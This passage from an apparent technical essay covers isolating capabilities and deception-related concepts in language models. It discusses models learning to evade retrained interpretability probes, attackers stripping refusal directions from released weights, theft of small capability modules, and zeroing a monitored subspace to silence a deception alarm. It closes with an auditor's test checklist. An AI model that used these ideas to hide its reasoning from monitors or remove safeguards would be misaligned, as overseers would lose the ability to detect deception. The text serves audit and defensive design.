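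Probes that the developer keeps retraining are more contentious than frozen ones. A model trained against a frozen probe has to change only enough to escape that probe, and an auditor may be able to fit a new one afterwards. If the probe is retrained every hundred steps, the model has to escape each new version, which could eventually make the concept unreadable. Elazar and Goldberg's result is somewhat reassuring because their adversary also kept learning during training, and a new classifier still found the information. But their encoders were far smaller than current language models.

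To preserve an independent test, Goodfire proposes using different tools for training and auditing. Developers would use tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, during training and save slower, more thorough ones for the final audit. Goodfire acknowledges that this is still hypothetical and that tools built on the same assumptions might fail together.

A strict version of Mowshowitz's rule would forbid anchoring but allow gradient routing with labels taken from text, because such routing doesn't use the model's internals. This is a reasonable default for now, since routing also has better evidence in language models. But the distinction between internals and outputs matters less than whether the model can lower its loss by becoming harder to read. The Google incident, for example, involved written text and still made the model less open, while anchoring's attractive penalty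 acts on activations and makes a concept easier to read. With either method, the reserved part can't serve as the independent test, because training shaped it.

### Who holds the weights

Isolation makes a part of the model easy to find and remove for anyone who can edit the weights. If that part is a harmful capability, this mostly favors the developer, who can delete it before releasing the model. Someone who downloads the edited model then has to supply the missing knowledge. In the Wikipedia experiment, this took far more text than undoing post-hoc unlearning did.

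Isolating a safeguard makes it easier to remove. If refusal depends on one known direction or module, anyone with the weights can remove it and leave the rest of the model intact. Attackers can already estimate a refusal direction in models trained the ordinary way. Anchoring refusal to a known axis would save them that step and, if the isolation worked well, reduce the damage from removing it. Fraser's plan to study refusal in small language models is useful research, but a developer who intends to publish a model's weights should want its safeguards entangled with its useful abilities.

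Isolation can help when the safeguard is an alarm that monitors the reserved subspace. If that subspace holds all the information the model uses to deceive, someone who zeroes it to disable the alarm also disables the deception. But if it holds only a copy of that information, zeroing it disables the alarm and leaves the deception intact.

A module that the developer keeps, such as a virology module for vetted laboratories, creates a different risk, because the developer has to protect both the module and the switch that controls access to it. A GRAM module adds about 6% to the parameters that the model runs. For a model with 5 billion parameters, that would be roughly 300 million, or 0.6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the general weights were already public, a thief would need only this small file to restore the capability. A forget adapter from GRAFT is even smaller relative to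 its model, and would give a thief a ready way to make the model misbehave. Developers who no longer need such modules should destroy them.

Switching a module off doesn't protect it once the weights are public, and the same is true of the Wikipedia sinks and the knowledge behind Token Inoculation. A switch can be enough on the developer's own servers if the access controls work and nobody copies the weights.

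### Tests an audit should run

An auditor should start by asking which labels, monitors and penalties the developer used in training, since none of them can serve as an independent check. It also helps to compare the model with a checkpoint from before any penalty was applied to its internals. The tests address three questions.

Is the concept found only in the reserved part?

- At every layer, compare the average activations outside the reserved part for examples with and without the concept. A clear difference means that isolation is incomplete, unless something else distinguishes the two sets of examples.
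- Train new nonlinear classifiers on the same activations. As a control, train them on a model that never learned the concept, because a powerful classifier can learn a distinction that the model itself doesn't make.
- Delete the reserved part and run a relearning test on what remains, with a filtered model as the control and several sizes of fine-tuning set.
- Before training, have the developer leave one whole kind of example unlabeled, such as lies by omission. Afterwards, check whether the model represents it in the reserved part. This is a harder test than removing labels at random.

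Does the reserved part hold anything else?

- Measure its activity on harmless text that resembles the target, such as fraud-prevention guides and novels about liars. The rate of false alarms on average text will be too optimistic.
- Delete it and test neighboring abilities one at a time. An average over all colors would have made the loss of cyan look minor, and an average over general knowledge could hide serious damage to medicine.

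Does the model use it?

- Raise and lower the activity in the reserved part and see whether the behavior changes accordingly, including on prompts unlike the labeled ones. Compare the effect with that of a random subspace or module of the same size.
- Run the model on two prompts that differ only in whether it has a reason to deceive. Copy the reserved activations from the deceptive run into the honest one, then do the reverse. If the model uses the reserved part to deceive, deception should appear in the first case and stop in the second.

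Auditors should repeat all of these tests after the last stage of training, because fine-tuning can move a concept. They also need enough trials, because a behavior that never occurs in n independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To rule out a deception rate above 1 in 10,000 conversations, an auditor would need about 30,000 trials with no deception, and a way to recognize deception that doesn't depend on the reserved part.
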